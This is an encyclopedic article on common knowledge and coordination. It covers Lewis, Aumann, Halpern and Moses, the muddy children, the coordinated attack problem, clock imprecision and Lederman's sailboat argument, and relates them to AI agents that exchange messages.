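# Common Knowledge and Coordination among AI Agents

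## What common knowledge is

A fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The concept is part of the theory of how agents act together, where an agent is any program or person that receives information and acts on it. Philosophers and economists used it first, to explain conventions and analyse games. Computer scientists later used it to work out what a network of machines can and cannot agree to do. It applies in the same way to AI agents, many of which now run on large language models and agree on joint actions by messaging each other.

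The term comes from the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) used common knowledge to help explain why people keep to conventions. *Common knowledge revisited* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1996) credits him with the first study of the idea. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), Robert Aumann gave his own mathematical definition and used it to prove a theorem about people whose opinions differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), Friedell had treated the idea mathematically even earlier, in a 1967 technical report.

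### Two agents with one plan

In the game that game theorists call a stag hunt, two agents, A and B, each choose between hunting a stag and hunting a hare without seeing the other's choice. Catching the stag takes both agents, and each gets 10 if they both hunt it. An agent that hunts the stag alone gets 0, and an agent that hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. These payoffs come from a four-player version that El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) ran with language models in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*. The table lists A's payoff first.

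| | B hunts stag | B hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| A hunts stag | 10, 10 | 0, 3 |
| A hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

An equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each agent, such that no agent can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, since an agent that switches drops from 10 to 3. Both hunting hares is also an equilibrium, since an agent that switches drops from 3 to 0. There is one more, in which each agent picks at random and hunts the stag with probability 0.3. Against such a partner the stag brings 0.3 × 10 = 3 on average, exactly what the hare brings. The game tips at the same figure: an agent does better with the stag if it puts the chance of the other's hunting above 0.3, and better with the hare if it puts that chance lower. (The figure depends on the payoffs. For those in *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026)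 it is one half.)

Both agents prefer the equilibrium that pays 10, but this preference alone gives neither of them a reason to hunt the stag. A has a reason to hunt if it expects B to hunt.

Now suppose an operator sends each agent the plan, "hunt the stag today", and any agent that doesn't receive it takes the hare. Both messages arrive, so both agents know the plan, but A cannot see B's inbox. If messages on this channel often get lost, so that A estimates a one in five chance that B has the plan, A takes the hare. B reasons the same way and also takes the hare.

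It would help if A learned that B's copy had arrived. But if A also knows that B has had no such news about A's copy, A can infer that B thinks A is unlikely to have the plan and will take the hare, so A had better take it too. A also takes the hare if B has had news of A's copy but A thinks this unlikely. On a more reliable channel, both might well hunt anyway, since a small doubt does not outweigh a prize of 10. But knowing the plan, and even knowing that the other agent knows it, can still not be enough for them to coordinate.

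People meet the same difficulty in ordinary conversation. *Definite reference and mutual knowledge* (Clark and Marshall, 1981) illustrates it with a series of stories about a cinema, the Roxy. Ann and Bob read in the early edition of the newspaper that the Roxy is showing *A Day at the Races*. The late edition corrects the film to *Monkey Business*. Later, Ann asks Bob whether he has ever seen the film showing at the Roxy tonight. If only Ann has seen the correction, Bob will think of the wrong film.

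In the next version, Bob also reads the correction and circles it in red, and Ann later sees his circle. Both now know the right film, and Ann knows that Bob knows. But Bob doesn't know that Ann has seen the late edition, so he will probably take her to mean *A Day at the Races*. In another version, Ann marks the correction in blue pencil and then watches unseen as Bob finds her mark. Now Ann knows that Bob knows that she knows. Bob could still misunderstand her question, because he did not notice her watching and supposes that she thinks he still believes the early edition. Clark and Marshall also give a method for constructing a similar story at every higher level.

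### Degrees of knowledge in a group

To state this exactly one needs a definition of knowing that fits a program as well as a person. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, built one out of information alone. An agent's view is all the information it has at a moment. Two situations in which an agent has the same view are indistinguishable to it. The agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible situation that it cannot distinguish from the actual one. (A situation here is a moment in a run, and a run is one complete possible history of the whole system of agents.)

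Suppose agent A has the plan in its inbox. If, in every possible run, a plan appears in an inbox only when an operator has sent it, A knows that the operator sent the plan. But even if B also has the plan, A does not know this if there is a possible run in which A's inbox looks the same and B's copy went missing.

Under this definition, an agent can know only what is true, because the actual situation is always among those it cannot rule out. An agent also knows everything that follows from its view, whether or not it has worked it out or could do so. This overstates what real agents know, but it is useful in proofs of impossibility, because an agent that cannot do something even with all the knowledge its full history supports cannot do it at all.

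For a group, Halpern and Moses distinguish several states of knowledge of a fact φ:

- Distributed knowledge, Dφ: someone who put together the views of all the members would know φ. If one agent knows that today is Tuesday and another knows that the museum closes on Tuesdays, the two have distributed knowledge that the museum is closed, though perhaps neither knows it.
- Someone knows, Sφ: at least one member knows φ.
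- Everyone knows, Eφ: each member knows φ.
- Shared knowledge to depth k, E^kφ: "everyone knows that everyone knows that … φ", with "everyone knows" repeated k times. E²φ means that everyone knows Eφ.
- Common knowledge, Cφ: E^kφ holds for every k, so that Cφ is the endless conjunction "Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and …".

Each of these states implies all the weaker ones:

Cφ ⇒ … ⇒ E^(k+1)φ ⇒ E^kφ ⇒ … ⇒ Eφ ⇒ Sφ ⇒ Dφ ⇒ φ

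Each level of E implies the one below it because only truths can be known: if everyone knows E^kφ, then E^kφ holds. Whether the levels differ depends on the system. When processors share one memory and their knowledge is just the contents of that memory, all the states of knowledge from D up to C coincide. These states differ in a network where each processor has its own memory. For example, a deadlock, in which several processes wait for each other forever, may be distributed knowledge long before any single machine detects it.

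### One state instead of an endless list

People seem to get common knowledge in one step, even though the endless conjunction makes it look like a great deal to learn. Herbert Clark, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes Ken and Maggy, who agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. Each must expect to meet there at noon, and must also take it that the two of them believe (a) that they both expect this and (b) that this whole statement, including b, is true. The statement can be short because it refers to itself.

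Halpern and Moses put the same thought as an equation. After the agreement Ken and Maggy are in some state X, and X holds exactly when everyone knows both φ and that X holds:

X = E(φ and X)

A solution of such an equation is called a fixed point, and this equation has several. A contradiction is one, because nobody can know something false, so the right-hand side is false as well. Common knowledge of both φ and any further fact is another. Cφ is the greatest fixed point, meaning the weakest solution, which every other solution implies.

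The two definitions agree. If any solution X holds, then everyone knows φ, which is Eφ, and everyone knows X. Since X implies Eφ, everyone also knows Eφ, which is E²φ. Repeating this step shows that X implies every level of the list. Conversely, if every level holds, then everyone knows φ and everyone knows each level, so the list as a whole solves the equation. The fixed-point form also has a practical advantage. Halpern and Moses obtained weaker variants of common knowledge by replacing E in the equation.

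### Chains of situations

A graph offers another way to check for common knowledge, without going through levels of "knows that". Each possible situation is a point, and for each agent A, a line marked A joins any two points where A has the same view. Eφ holds in a situation if φ is true at every point one step away, including the situation itself, since an agent cannot distinguish it from itself. E^kφ holds if φ is true at every point within k steps, whichever agents' lines the steps follow. Cφ holds if φ is true at every point reachable in any finite number of steps.

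Aumann used the same argument in 1976. He described each person's information as a division of the possible states of the world into blocks. The person knows which block contains the actual state but cannot tell apart the states within it. Two people's blocks are linked when they share a state, and an event is common knowledge when it includes every state that chains of linked blocks connect to the actual one.

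One bad situation at the far end of a chain therefore prevents common knowledge, even if every agent is certain that this situation is not the actual one.

### The muddy children

Some children in a group have muddy foreheads. Each child sees the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father says that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that her own is muddy. The children are perceptive, truthful and good at reasoning, and they answer simultaneously. If k children are muddy, everyone answers "no" to the first k − 1 questions, and the muddy children answer "yes" to the kth.

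With two children, Alice and Bob, the muddy children puzzle has four possible situations. If 1 means muddy, 0 means clean and Alice is listed first, they are 11, 10, 01 and 00. Both children are in fact muddy, so the actual situation is 11. Before the father speaks, Alice sees mud on Bob but cannot tell 11 from 01. In 01, Bob would see that Alice is clean and could not tell 01 from 00, where nobody is muddy. So 00 is two steps from 11, where each step links situations that one of the children cannot tell apart. The fact that at least one child is muddy, called m, is true in 11 and in every situation one step away, so both children know m. But m is false in 00, which is two steps away through 01, so Alice does not know that Bob knows m.

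The father's announcement deletes 00. Both children still answer "no" to his first question, Alice because she can't rule out 01 and Bob because he can't rule out 10. But in 01 Bob would have seen no mud and said "yes", so his "no" deletes 01. Alice's "no" deletes 10 in the same way. Only 11 is left, so both answer "yes" to the second question.

Now suppose a third child, Carol, is muddy as well. There are eight situations, and the actual one is 111. Alice cannot rule out 011. In 011 Bob could not rule out 001, and in 001 Carol could not rule out 000. It takes three steps to reach a situation without mud, so E²m holds and E³m fails. The announcement deletes 000. The first round of "no" deletes the three situations with exactly one muddy child, because that child would have said "yes". The second round deletes the three with exactly two, because those two would have reasoned as Alice and Bob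 did above and said "yes" at the second question. At the third question all three say "yes".

The children need the father's announcement even though each of them could already see mud. Without it, 000 is still possible, and a child who was the only muddy one would also answer "no", since she could not exclude that everyone was clean. The children would therefore all answer "no" in the first round whatever the situation, so their answers would rule out no possibilities. The same holds for every later round, and Halpern and Moses prove by induction that the children go on answering "no" forever.

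With k muddy children, E^(k−1)m holds before the announcement and E^k m does not. The muddy children need only E^k m, but the announcement makes m common knowledge, which is stronger. The announcement helps because it is public. If the father had taken each child aside, unnoticed by the others, and told her the same thing, it would not have helped, because no child would have learned anything about what the others knew.

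The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls an event public if everybody knows of it whenever it happens. In general, a public event is common knowledge as soon as it occurs. Each step in a chain links situations that some agent cannot tell apart, and every agent can tell that the event has happened, so no chain can lead from a situation in which it has happened to one in which it has not. For their father's announcement to become common knowledge in this way, the children must already have common knowledge that all of them hear and understand what he announces.

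### Where it comes from

If common knowledge rests on earlier common knowledge, it has to start somewhere. Clark and Marshall describe two ordinary sources, being present together at an event and belonging to the same community. They call common knowledge "mutual knowledge", a term other writers use for what everyone knows, whether or not they know that others know it.

In their example of joint presence, Ann and Bob sit on either side of a table with a candle on it, and each sees the other looking at the candle. Ann assumes that Bob is looking at the same time as she is, that he is paying attention, and that he is rational enough to draw the conclusions she would draw in his place, so she concludes that he knows about the candle. He can conclude the same about her, she can foresee that he will, and so on for as many steps as they like. In practice they don't need to go far, because what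 they both see justifies every step.

Weaker evidence requires stronger assumptions. If Ann and Bob looked at the candle an hour ago, Ann must assume that Bob remembers it. If she only tells him about a candle she bought yesterday, she must assume that he understood her.

People can have common knowledge because they belong to the same community, even without a shared scene. Licensed drivers have common knowledge of what a red light means, though most of them have never met. In such cases, Ann needs to assume that she and Bob both belong to the community and that everyone in it knows the fact in question. Their membership must itself be common knowledge. Two people at Stanford University can misunderstand each other about "the library" if one does not realise that the other knows they are both from Stanford. Clark and Marshall suggest that people establish common knowledge of membership through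 some form of joint presence, such as a conversation, which makes joint presence the more basic source of common knowledge.

Halpern and Moses applied both sources of common knowledge to machines. Community membership corresponds to the information each processor is guaranteed to have because it is in the system, such as information a designer put there beforehand. Joint presence is much harder to reproduce, because processors that only exchange messages have no shared setting. Halpern and Moses illustrate this difficulty with the example of two generals who must attack together but can communicate only through a messenger whom the enemy may capture.

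## Why messages that may be lost or delayed cannot create common knowledge

Two divisions of an army occupy separate hilltops above a valley where the enemy waits. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. They have no plan yet. General A wants to arrange an attack for the next day, but neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who normally takes an hour to make the trip but may get lost in the dark or be captured. On this night he gets through every time. How long do the generals need to arrange their attack?

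Messages that may be lost or delayed cannot create common knowledge. Computer scientists illustrate this with the coordinated attack problem. Akkoyunlu and colleagues published an early version in 1975, and Halpern and Moses took theirs from Jim Gray's 1978 notes on database operating systems.

### Why no number of messages is enough

Suppose A sends the message "attack at dawn" and it arrives. A does not know this. The enemy may have captured the messenger, in which case B will stay in camp, so A will not attack yet. B realizes this and sends the messenger back with a confirmation. When it arrives, A knows that B has the plan. But B doesn't know whether the confirmation got through, and B knows that A won't attack without it. So A has to confirm the confirmation, and the problem repeats, because whichever general sent the latest message cannot tell whether it arrived.

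This rules out only one way of exchanging confirmations. A general proof has to cover every protocol, meaning every fixed rule that determines what each general sends and whether he attacks, given what he has seen so far. Fagin and colleagues credit Yemini and Cohen (1979) with such a proof. Halpern and Moses give a short version by induction on the number of messages delivered before the attack.

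If the messenger delivers nothing, B has not heard of any attack, so the generals cannot attack together. Assume that k deliveries are never enough, and suppose that some protocol leads to an attack after k + 1. The general who sent the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived, so he would attack even if it had been lost. Since the protocol never lets one general attack alone, the other general must then attack too, without receiving that message. So k deliveries are enough, which contradicts the assumption.

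The proof needs each of its premises. Any message can be lost without the sender knowing. The generals follow a deterministic protocol and require guaranteed coordination. They do not attack if no messages arrive, which rules out an attack agreed on beforehand.

This story leaves out the payoffs and probabilities a game theorist might expect, and Halpern (2018) explains why in *A Computer Scientist Looks at Game Theory*. Both generals want the same thing, so assigning a high payoff to a joint attack, a middling one to staying put and a low one to attacking alone would not change the problem. Including a probability of message loss would raise new issues, but that probability is often very hard to estimate in real networks, for example because messages fail when traffic is congested. If the generals accept some risk, a protocol can make it very probable, under suitable assumptions about delivery,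 that if one attacks, so does the other.

### One more level with each delivery

Each delivered message still adds one level of knowledge. Let φ be the fact that A wants to attack, which A knows from the start. When the first message arrives, B learns φ too, so everyone knows φ, written Eφ. When the second arrives, A learns that B knows φ, which gives E²φ. In general, after k deliveries the generals have reached E^kφ but not E^(k+1)φ.

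A chain of situations shows why it brings them no further. Suppose the generals go on confirming until a message is lost, and consider the possible situations some time after that. The letter between two situations marks the general who cannot tell them apart:

A has no wish to attack —B— 0 delivered —A— 1 delivered —B— 2 delivered —A— 3 delivered …

For example, if A has sent the plan and heard nothing back, the messenger may have disappeared on the way out (0 delivered) or on the way back (1 delivered). The fact φ is true everywhere except at the left end. From "3 delivered" the left end is four steps away, so E³φ holds and E⁴φ fails. After a million deliveries, the left end is a million and one steps away. Common knowledge requires φ to be true at the end of every chain, however long, so φ is still not common knowledge.

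Unlike the muddy children, the generals need more than a finite level of mutual knowledge, because an attack guaranteed to be simultaneous requires common knowledge of the attack. Halpern and Moses prove this requirement separately.

### When messages may never arrive, or arrive at any time

Halpern and Moses extend the generals' failure to any group of two or more agents and to any fact. They count communication as not guaranteed if two conditions hold:

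- At any moment of any run, it is possible that no message will arrive from then on.
- If an agent receives nothing during some interval, it cannot rule out that none of the others received anything during that interval either.

In both conditions, the alternative run has the same starting states and the same clock readings as the original.

Their Theorem 5 compares any run of such a system, at any time t, with a second run that begins the same way and has the same clock readings, but in which no messages have arrived by t. A fact is common knowledge at t in the first run if and only if it is common knowledge at t in the second.

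The proof uses the same kind of induction as the generals' proof. If a member of the group cannot tell two situations apart, a fact is common knowledge in both or in neither, because the same chains connect to both. If k + 1 messages have arrived by time t in some run, then some agent other than the receiver of the last message has heard nothing since it arrived. By the second condition, that agent cannot rule out a run in which the last message never arrived. The same facts are therefore common knowledge in both runs, and the new run contains at most k deliveries. Repeating this step eventually removes all the messages.

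In a run where no messages are delivered, the generals do not attack, so it is not common knowledge that they are attacking. By Theorem 5, it never becomes common knowledge in any other run either, however many messages are delivered. Since the generals can attack together only if it is common knowledge that they are attacking, neither general ever attacks under any correct protocol.

The theorem allows for some new common knowledge. If every agent can see one global clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, whether or not any messages are sent. Messages that may be lost or delayed can neither create common knowledge nor destroy it.

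Theorem 7 shows that a channel with no limit on delay cannot create common knowledge even if it never loses a message, perhaps because the sender keeps repeating each one until a copy gets through. The proof of Theorem 5 uses only the second of its two conditions, so Halpern and Moses can replace the first with a weaker one, that from any moment on there may be a silence of any finite length, and reach the same conclusion. Until a late message arrives, nobody can tell it from a lost one. Halpern concludes that in a system with unbounded delays, it is never common knowledge that any message has been delivered.

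### A delay of zero or ε seconds

Halpern and Moses use a small example to show that messages may fail to create common knowledge even when every message arrives and the delay has a limit. Two processors, R2 and D2, have common knowledge that any message from R2 reaches D2 either immediately or after exactly ε seconds. At time t_S, R2 sends a message m that does not mention the time. It arrives at time t_D, which is either t_S or t_S + ε.

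D2 knows on arrival that R2 has sent m. R2 cannot be sure that D2 knows this until t_S + ε, when even a slow message would have arrived. D2 must allow for the possibility that m came at once, in which case R2 will become sure only at t_D + ε. So D2 has to wait until t_D + ε before it knows that R2 knows that D2 knows. R2 in turn must allow for a slow message, which would make t_D + ε equal to t_S + 2ε, and so it has to wait until then for the next level. If R2 sends m at noon and ε is one second, the times are:

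| State of knowledge about the sending of m | Holds from |
|---|---|
| D2 knows | arrival, at 12:00:00 or 12:00:01 |
| R2 knows that D2 knows | 12:00:01 |
| D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 knows | one second after arrival |
| R2 knows that D2 knows that R2 knows that D2 knows | 12:00:02 |
| "R2 knows that D2 knows", repeated k times | k seconds after noon |

Each additional level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so R2 and D2 never reach it.

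The pair cannot reach common knowledge however small ε is. Fagin and colleagues describe a similar pair, Alice and Bob, whose messages arrive within one nanosecond. At a nanosecond per level, they gain a billion levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge every second, but they never have common knowledge because it requires infinitely many levels.

The same result follows from a chain of runs. D2 cannot distinguish a message that took a second to arrive from one that was sent a second later and arrived at once, and R2 cannot tell which of these two delays a message it sends will have. Alternating these two uncertainties leads from the actual run to one in which R2 sends m a second later, then two seconds later, and so on. Whatever time it is now, the chain eventually reaches a run in which R2 has not yet sent m.

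### Why everyone must learn at once

R2 and D2 fail because neither can know that φ is common knowledge before the other does. If φ is common knowledge in a group, every member knows that it is, by the equation X = E(φ and X). And if even one member knows that φ is common knowledge, then it is, because only truths can be known, so all the others know it too.

Suppose φ is not common knowledge at one tick of time but is at the next, and some member's view stays the same. What an agent knows depends only on its view, so this member knows the same things at both ticks. At the second tick it knows that φ is common knowledge, so it must also have known this at the first, when it was false. An agent cannot know something false, so the views of all the members must change in the same tick.

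A writer on the programming blog emptysqua.re, who finds the published proof of Theorem 5 baffling, offers an intuition based on this point. Messages can create common knowledge only if they reach all the agents at the same moment, but an agent that receives its message cannot tell at that moment whether the others have received theirs.

The argument assumes only that an agent's knowledge depends on its own history and that whatever an agent knows is true. Halpern and Moses prove all three theorems for every notion of knowledge with these two properties, including those that account for an agent's limited computing power. So the results do not depend on agents knowing everything that follows from the information they have.

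The outcome does change if what agents treat as known no longer has to be true. R2 could treat the message as common knowledge on sending it, and D2 on receiving it. R2 would then be wrong for at most ε seconds, after which the two would agree. Halpern and Moses compare this to a database whose sites record a transaction at slightly different times. Until the last site records it, the sites have inconsistent histories, and agents that act in that interval may fail to coordinate.

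### Clocks that are slightly out of step

Theorem 8 extends the impossibility to any system with what Halpern and Moses call temporal imprecision. A system has temporal imprecision if, for any run up to any time t and any agent B, there is another possible run in which B goes through the same events slightly later, while the other agents go through theirs at the same times as before. Such a run must exist for every lag below some small limit. In these systems, a fact is common knowledge at time t if and only if it was common knowledge at the start of the run.

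The proof works backwards through time. At time t, agent A cannot tell the actual run from the run in which B lags. In the lagging run, B has the same view at t that it had slightly earlier in the actual run. A line marked A followed by a line marked B therefore connects the actual run at t to the same run slightly earlier. Repeating these steps leads back to the beginning, and a fact that is common knowledge at one point on this chain is common knowledge at all of them.

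Halpern and Moses show that temporal imprecision arises when nobody knows exactly when each agent starts and nobody knows exactly how long each message takes, even if there are known limits. For example, B might start a fraction of a second late, with its clock set back to match, while every message to B takes that much longer and every message from B takes that much less time. B then sends and receives everything at the usual readings of its own clock, and the others receive B's messages at the usual times, so no agent can notice the difference. Halpern and Moses argue that essentially all practical systems have these uncertainties, so that strictly speaking no new fact can become common knowledge in them.

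The same applies to people. The muddy children understand their father at slightly different, uncertain times, so his announcement does not strictly become common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, add that internet delays vary, so no new idea from a video meeting is common knowledge when the meeting ends. Two people who look each other in the eye and shake hands on a deal do not have common knowledge of it either.

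Fagin and colleagues respond that how finely a model needs to measure time depends on what the children have to do. Suppose each child takes between 8 and 10 milliseconds to take in what the father says. A model that counts time in rounds of questions and answers leaves out this imprecision, so the children attain common knowledge in it. This simpler model is good enough if the children need only give the right answers in each round, because they also do so in the more detailed model. It is not good enough if they must answer at exactly the same instant. Theorem 8 therefore applies to a model only if its units of time are small enough to show the imprecision.

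Gonczarowski and Moses instead redefine common knowledge by tying each person's knowledge to an event rather than a shared moment. Under their definition, the sender, when she sends the message, knows that the receiver, when he receives it, knows that the sender, when she sends it, knows, and so on. This agrees with the usual definition if knowledge does not change over time. If it does change, people can have common knowledge without simultaneity. In one of their examples, a carrier pigeon takes between seven and eight hours to deliver a note. The note's content is common knowledge in the new sense between the sender at departure and the receiver at arrival.

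The new definition helps only if the pigeon's arrival is guaranteed. It requires a pair of events such that in every possible run either both happen or neither does. A pigeon that may get lost can depart without arriving, so its departure and arrival are not such a pair. The new definition therefore handles uncertain delay but does not help the two generals, whose messenger may never arrive.

### Where common knowledge can still arise

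Some systems also escape these results under the usual definition. If R2 and D2 have common knowledge that every message takes exactly ε seconds, however large ε is, the sending of m becomes common knowledge at t_S + ε. R2 can count off the seconds, and D2 receives m just as R2 finishes counting, so both views change at the same time.

A global clock can make common knowledge possible even when the delay varies within a known limit, provided that the message includes the time it was sent. R2 sends "it is now t_S", followed by m. Both processors know that the message will have arrived by t_S + ε, and both see the clock reach that time, so the sending becomes common knowledge at that instant. D2 knows how long the message took and R2 does not, but this makes no difference. Without the timestamp, D2 could read the arrival time on the clock but could not work out the sending time, and the chain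 of ever later runs would still exist.

A prior agreement can replace the date. In a variant on emptysqua.re, the generals have reliable messengers with a known maximum delay, and they have agreed that A will send any proposal at least that long before the proposed time. "Attack at noon tomorrow" then becomes common knowledge at noon, without a reply from B. In both versions the clocks must agree perfectly. If either general has any doubt about when the other's clock shows noon, they cannot become sure of the plan simultaneously.

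Perfect clocks would not solve the generals' problem in the original story. Theorem 5 compares runs with identical clock readings, so it holds however accurate the clocks are. As long as the messenger may disappear, A cannot be sure that B will have the plan by any given hour.

Agents can also have common knowledge of an event they observe together, without exchanging messages. An example from emptysqua.re is a thunderstorm that each general knows the other must have noticed. The storm would help them only if they had agreed beforehand to attack during the next storm.

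Theorem 8 does not rule out common knowledge that exists from the start. Any fact that is true at every moment of every possible run is common knowledge throughout, because no chain can lead to a situation where it is false. The rules of a protocol can be common knowledge in this way, as can a guaranteed limit on delays or anything else a designer builds into all the agents beforehand. This solution is unavailable in the generals' story because the generals have no initial plan.

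Shared memory is another exception. If each processor's view is just the content of one common memory, anything one processor knows is common knowledge, because a change to the memory changes all their views at once. But if each processor reads the memory at its own time and acts on its own copy, the copies can differ and the uncertainty returns. This is one reason to ask whether a text shared by several language models works as shared memory.

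### An alarm clock without a display

Common knowledge can also fail without loss or delay. *Unattainability of Common Knowledge in Asymmetric Games with Imperfect Information* (Farestam and Gurov, 2025) describes a human and an AI assistant who share an alarm clock. The clock has no display and two buttons: a reset button, which turns the alarm off, and a toggle button, which switches it between on and off. The human may have pressed a button while asleep, so in the morning they do not know whether the alarm is on.

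The AI can read the alarm's state from the clock's memory, but it cannot press the buttons or see which one the human presses. The AI and the human cannot communicate. In the model, both remember everything they have observed and know how many times the human has pressed a button.

After one reset, both know that the alarm is off. But if it was on beforehand, the AI cannot tell a reset from a toggle, and a human who had pressed toggle would not know the alarm's new state. If the alarm was in fact off all along, the chain is:

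off, reset, off —human— on, reset, off —AI— on, toggle, off —human— off, toggle, on

The alarm is on at the right end of the chain, three steps away, so E² of "the alarm is off" holds and E³ fails. Every further reset makes the chain two steps longer, so after n resets the human and the AI have E^(2n) but not E^(2n+1). Farestam and Gurov state these levels for any starting state, but they are correct only if the alarm was off to begin with. If it was on, the chain is one step shorter and E^(2n) already fails. In both cases, no number of resets gives the human and the AI common knowledge.

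Farestam and Gurov conclude that five resets could mislead an AI that can follow only ten levels of "knows that". The proof doesn't require the observer to be an AI, though, and the result depends heavily on the clock having no display. If the clock showed its state, and the human and the AI had common knowledge that both could see it, a single reset would make it common knowledge that the alarm was off.

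## Whether finite agents, human or artificial, ever have common knowledge

Messages that may fail to arrive cannot create common knowledge, but the theorems do not rule out other sources, such as an event in plain sight or a rule that a designer builds into every agent. There are two objections to these sources. The first is that no finite mind could hold the infinite hierarchy that common knowledge contains. The second is that two observers never see exactly the same thing, and this small difference prevents common knowledge of anything they look at.

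### Infinitely many beliefs in a finite mind

Nobody can think through all the levels of common knowledge one by one. *Uncommon Knowledge* (Lederman, 2017) quotes the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, who wrote that common belief would require "an infinitely large mental capacity". *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* (2024) cites Sperber and Wilson's similar complaint that people would have to complete an infinite series of checks before they could coordinate.

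Lederman doubts that people have common knowledge, but he rejects the objection that a finite mind cannot know infinitely many things. He knows that the number of unicorns is not exactly one, not exactly two, and so on for every positive number, though he has never gone through the list. Any theory of belief has to allow for this, and it can then treat the levels of common knowledge the same way. The fixed-point equation X = E(φ and X) gives the whole hierarchy in one line, much as a child can grasp all the whole numbers from zero and the rule "add one".

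That explains how a finite mind could be in state X, but not how anyone enters it. To know that X holds, Ann must first know that Bob knows it, and Bob must first know that she does. Cubitt and Sugden (2003), in *Common Knowledge, Salience and Convention*, find an answer in Lewis's original theory, which later game theorists had largely overlooked. Lewis described how people reason their way to common knowledge, and he based his account on reasons to believe instead of knowledge.

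Suppose Ann and Bob are standing together under a station loudspeaker when an announcer says that their train leaves from platform 4. Call this situation S. Lewis's account, in Cubitt and Sugden's version, needs four conditions:

1. If S holds, Ann and Bob each have reason to believe that it does.
2. If either has reason to believe S, that person also has reason to believe that the other has reason to believe S.
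3. If either has reason to believe S, that person also has reason to believe that the train leaves from platform 4.
4. They share standards of reasoning, so that each has reason to believe that the other would draw the same conclusions from S.

Conditions 1 and 3 give Ann reason to believe that the train leaves from platform 4. Condition 2 gives her reason to believe that Bob has reason to believe S. Condition 4 lets her attribute her own inference to him, so S also gives her reason to believe that he has reason to believe that the train leaves from platform 4. Bob can reach the matching conclusion about her, she can attribute that to him too, and the step repeats without end.

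Ann and Bob have infinitely many reasons, but they need not form infinitely many beliefs. Having these reasons is also weaker than having common knowledge, because people can have reason to believe something false. If Bob was distracted and missed the announcement, Ann still has reason to believe that he has reason to believe it. The two generals could not rely on such reasons to guarantee a coordinated attack. Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, cite evidence that Lewis later considered "common knowledge" the wrong name for what he had defined.

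### The sailboat

Lederman's own argument assumes ideal reasoners. In the example, two of them, Roman and Columba, are on a game show and can clearly see the stage and each other's faces. The hosts bring out a toy sailboat with a mast 100 cm tall, then replace it with one whose mast is 300 cm tall. Under the rules, each player wins $1,000 if the second mast is taller and both press their buttons. Otherwise, anyone who pressed pays $100.

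It seems obvious that this mast's being taller than 100 cm is public between them. Theories that explain publicity by common knowledge therefore imply that two ideal reasoners have common knowledge of it. Lederman argues from three premises that they do not:

- Each player knows whatever follows logically from what he or she knows, at least for the sentences in the argument.
- If the mast looks a certain height to a player, that player cannot rule out that it really is that height.
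- If the mast looks a certain height to one player, that player cannot rule out that it looks 3% shorter to the other.

In the story, the hosts teach the players all this in public, so the theories being challenged imply that the premises are common knowledge too. Lederman supposes that people pick the taller of two objects 80% of the time when the heights differ by 3%. He chose 3% for illustration, but two experiments on similar tasks gave figures of about 2.3% and 4%, at slightly different levels of accuracy. The argument works with any positive figure. Being right 80% of the time isn't enough for knowledge, just as nobody knows that a coin with an 80% chance of landing heads will land heads.

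Suppose the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman. He cannot rule out that it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. If it did, she could not rule out that it looked 282 cm tall to him. Each step lowers the apparent height by 3%, so it is 163 cm after 20 steps and 97 cm after 37. By the second premise, one more step leads to a situation in which the mast really is 97 cm tall. So "the mast is taller than 100 cm" is not shared knowledge to depth 38, and therefore not common knowledge.

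The chain resembles the one for agents whose clocks are slightly out of sync, but with height instead of time. The argument doesn't require the players to doubt their own minds, since it still works in a model Lederman constructs where both know exactly how the mast looks to them.

He then extends the argument to width, curvature and colour. Enough small distortions can turn the sailboat into a sheet of canvas on a pole, spoken words into animal noises, and even Roman into a rock. Rocks know nothing, so at some level the players cannot rule out that Roman knows nothing, and at the next level they share no knowledge at all. Lederman admits that these extensions need demanding premises, since people seldom have public information about the limits of their own perception. He presents the absence of all common knowledge as a hypothesis worth exploring, not a proven result.

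### What the replies give up

One response is to reject the third premise. *Who's afraid of common knowledge?* describes a reply by Immerman, who holds that people sometimes know that a thing does not look slightly different to somebody else. Lederman states the premise for every height, so a single exception makes it false. But one exception would not by itself restore common knowledge, because a chain with steps of another size could skip that height. The exceptions would have to block every chain down to 100 cm.

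Thomason sees this as a form of scepticism that needs a philosophical remedy, not a technical one. Ordinary knowledge survives the possibility of illusion because people may disregard possibilities that are irrelevant in the circumstances, and common knowledge might survive in the same way. But the individual steps in Lederman's chain are not far-fetched, since people misjudge a 3% difference one time in five. Only the possibilities at the far end are absurd, so anyone who wants to disregard them has to say where in the chain possibilities become irrelevant.

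*Who's afraid of common knowledge?* accepts the argument against common knowledge for ordinary people but rejects it for ideally rational ones, because they are never ignorant of each other's minds in the way the premise requires. Economists and linguists can then keep their theories, which are about ideal people, but ideal people are no longer a simplified version of real ones. A frictionless plane is a good model because real surfaces behave more and more like it as friction falls. In some games, however, players with ever deeper shared knowledge come no closer to doing what they would do with common knowledge.

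Bozdag and Roy grant that Roman and Columba lack common knowledge but argue that they have what Lewis described, and that this is what "public" means. Roman cannot rule out that the mast is 291 cm tall, but he has no reason to believe that it is. He has reason to believe that if it were, Columba would have reason to believe that its height was around 291 cm. Without a reason to believe the "if" part, he cannot conclude that Columba has such a reason. The heights that the players cannot rule out can therefore fall below 100 cm as they reason about each other's knowledge, while both still have reason, at every level, to believe that the mast is taller than that. Bozdag and Roy assume from the start that the scene on stage meets Lewis's conditions, so they show only that his account is consistent with the example, not that people are in fact in such a state.

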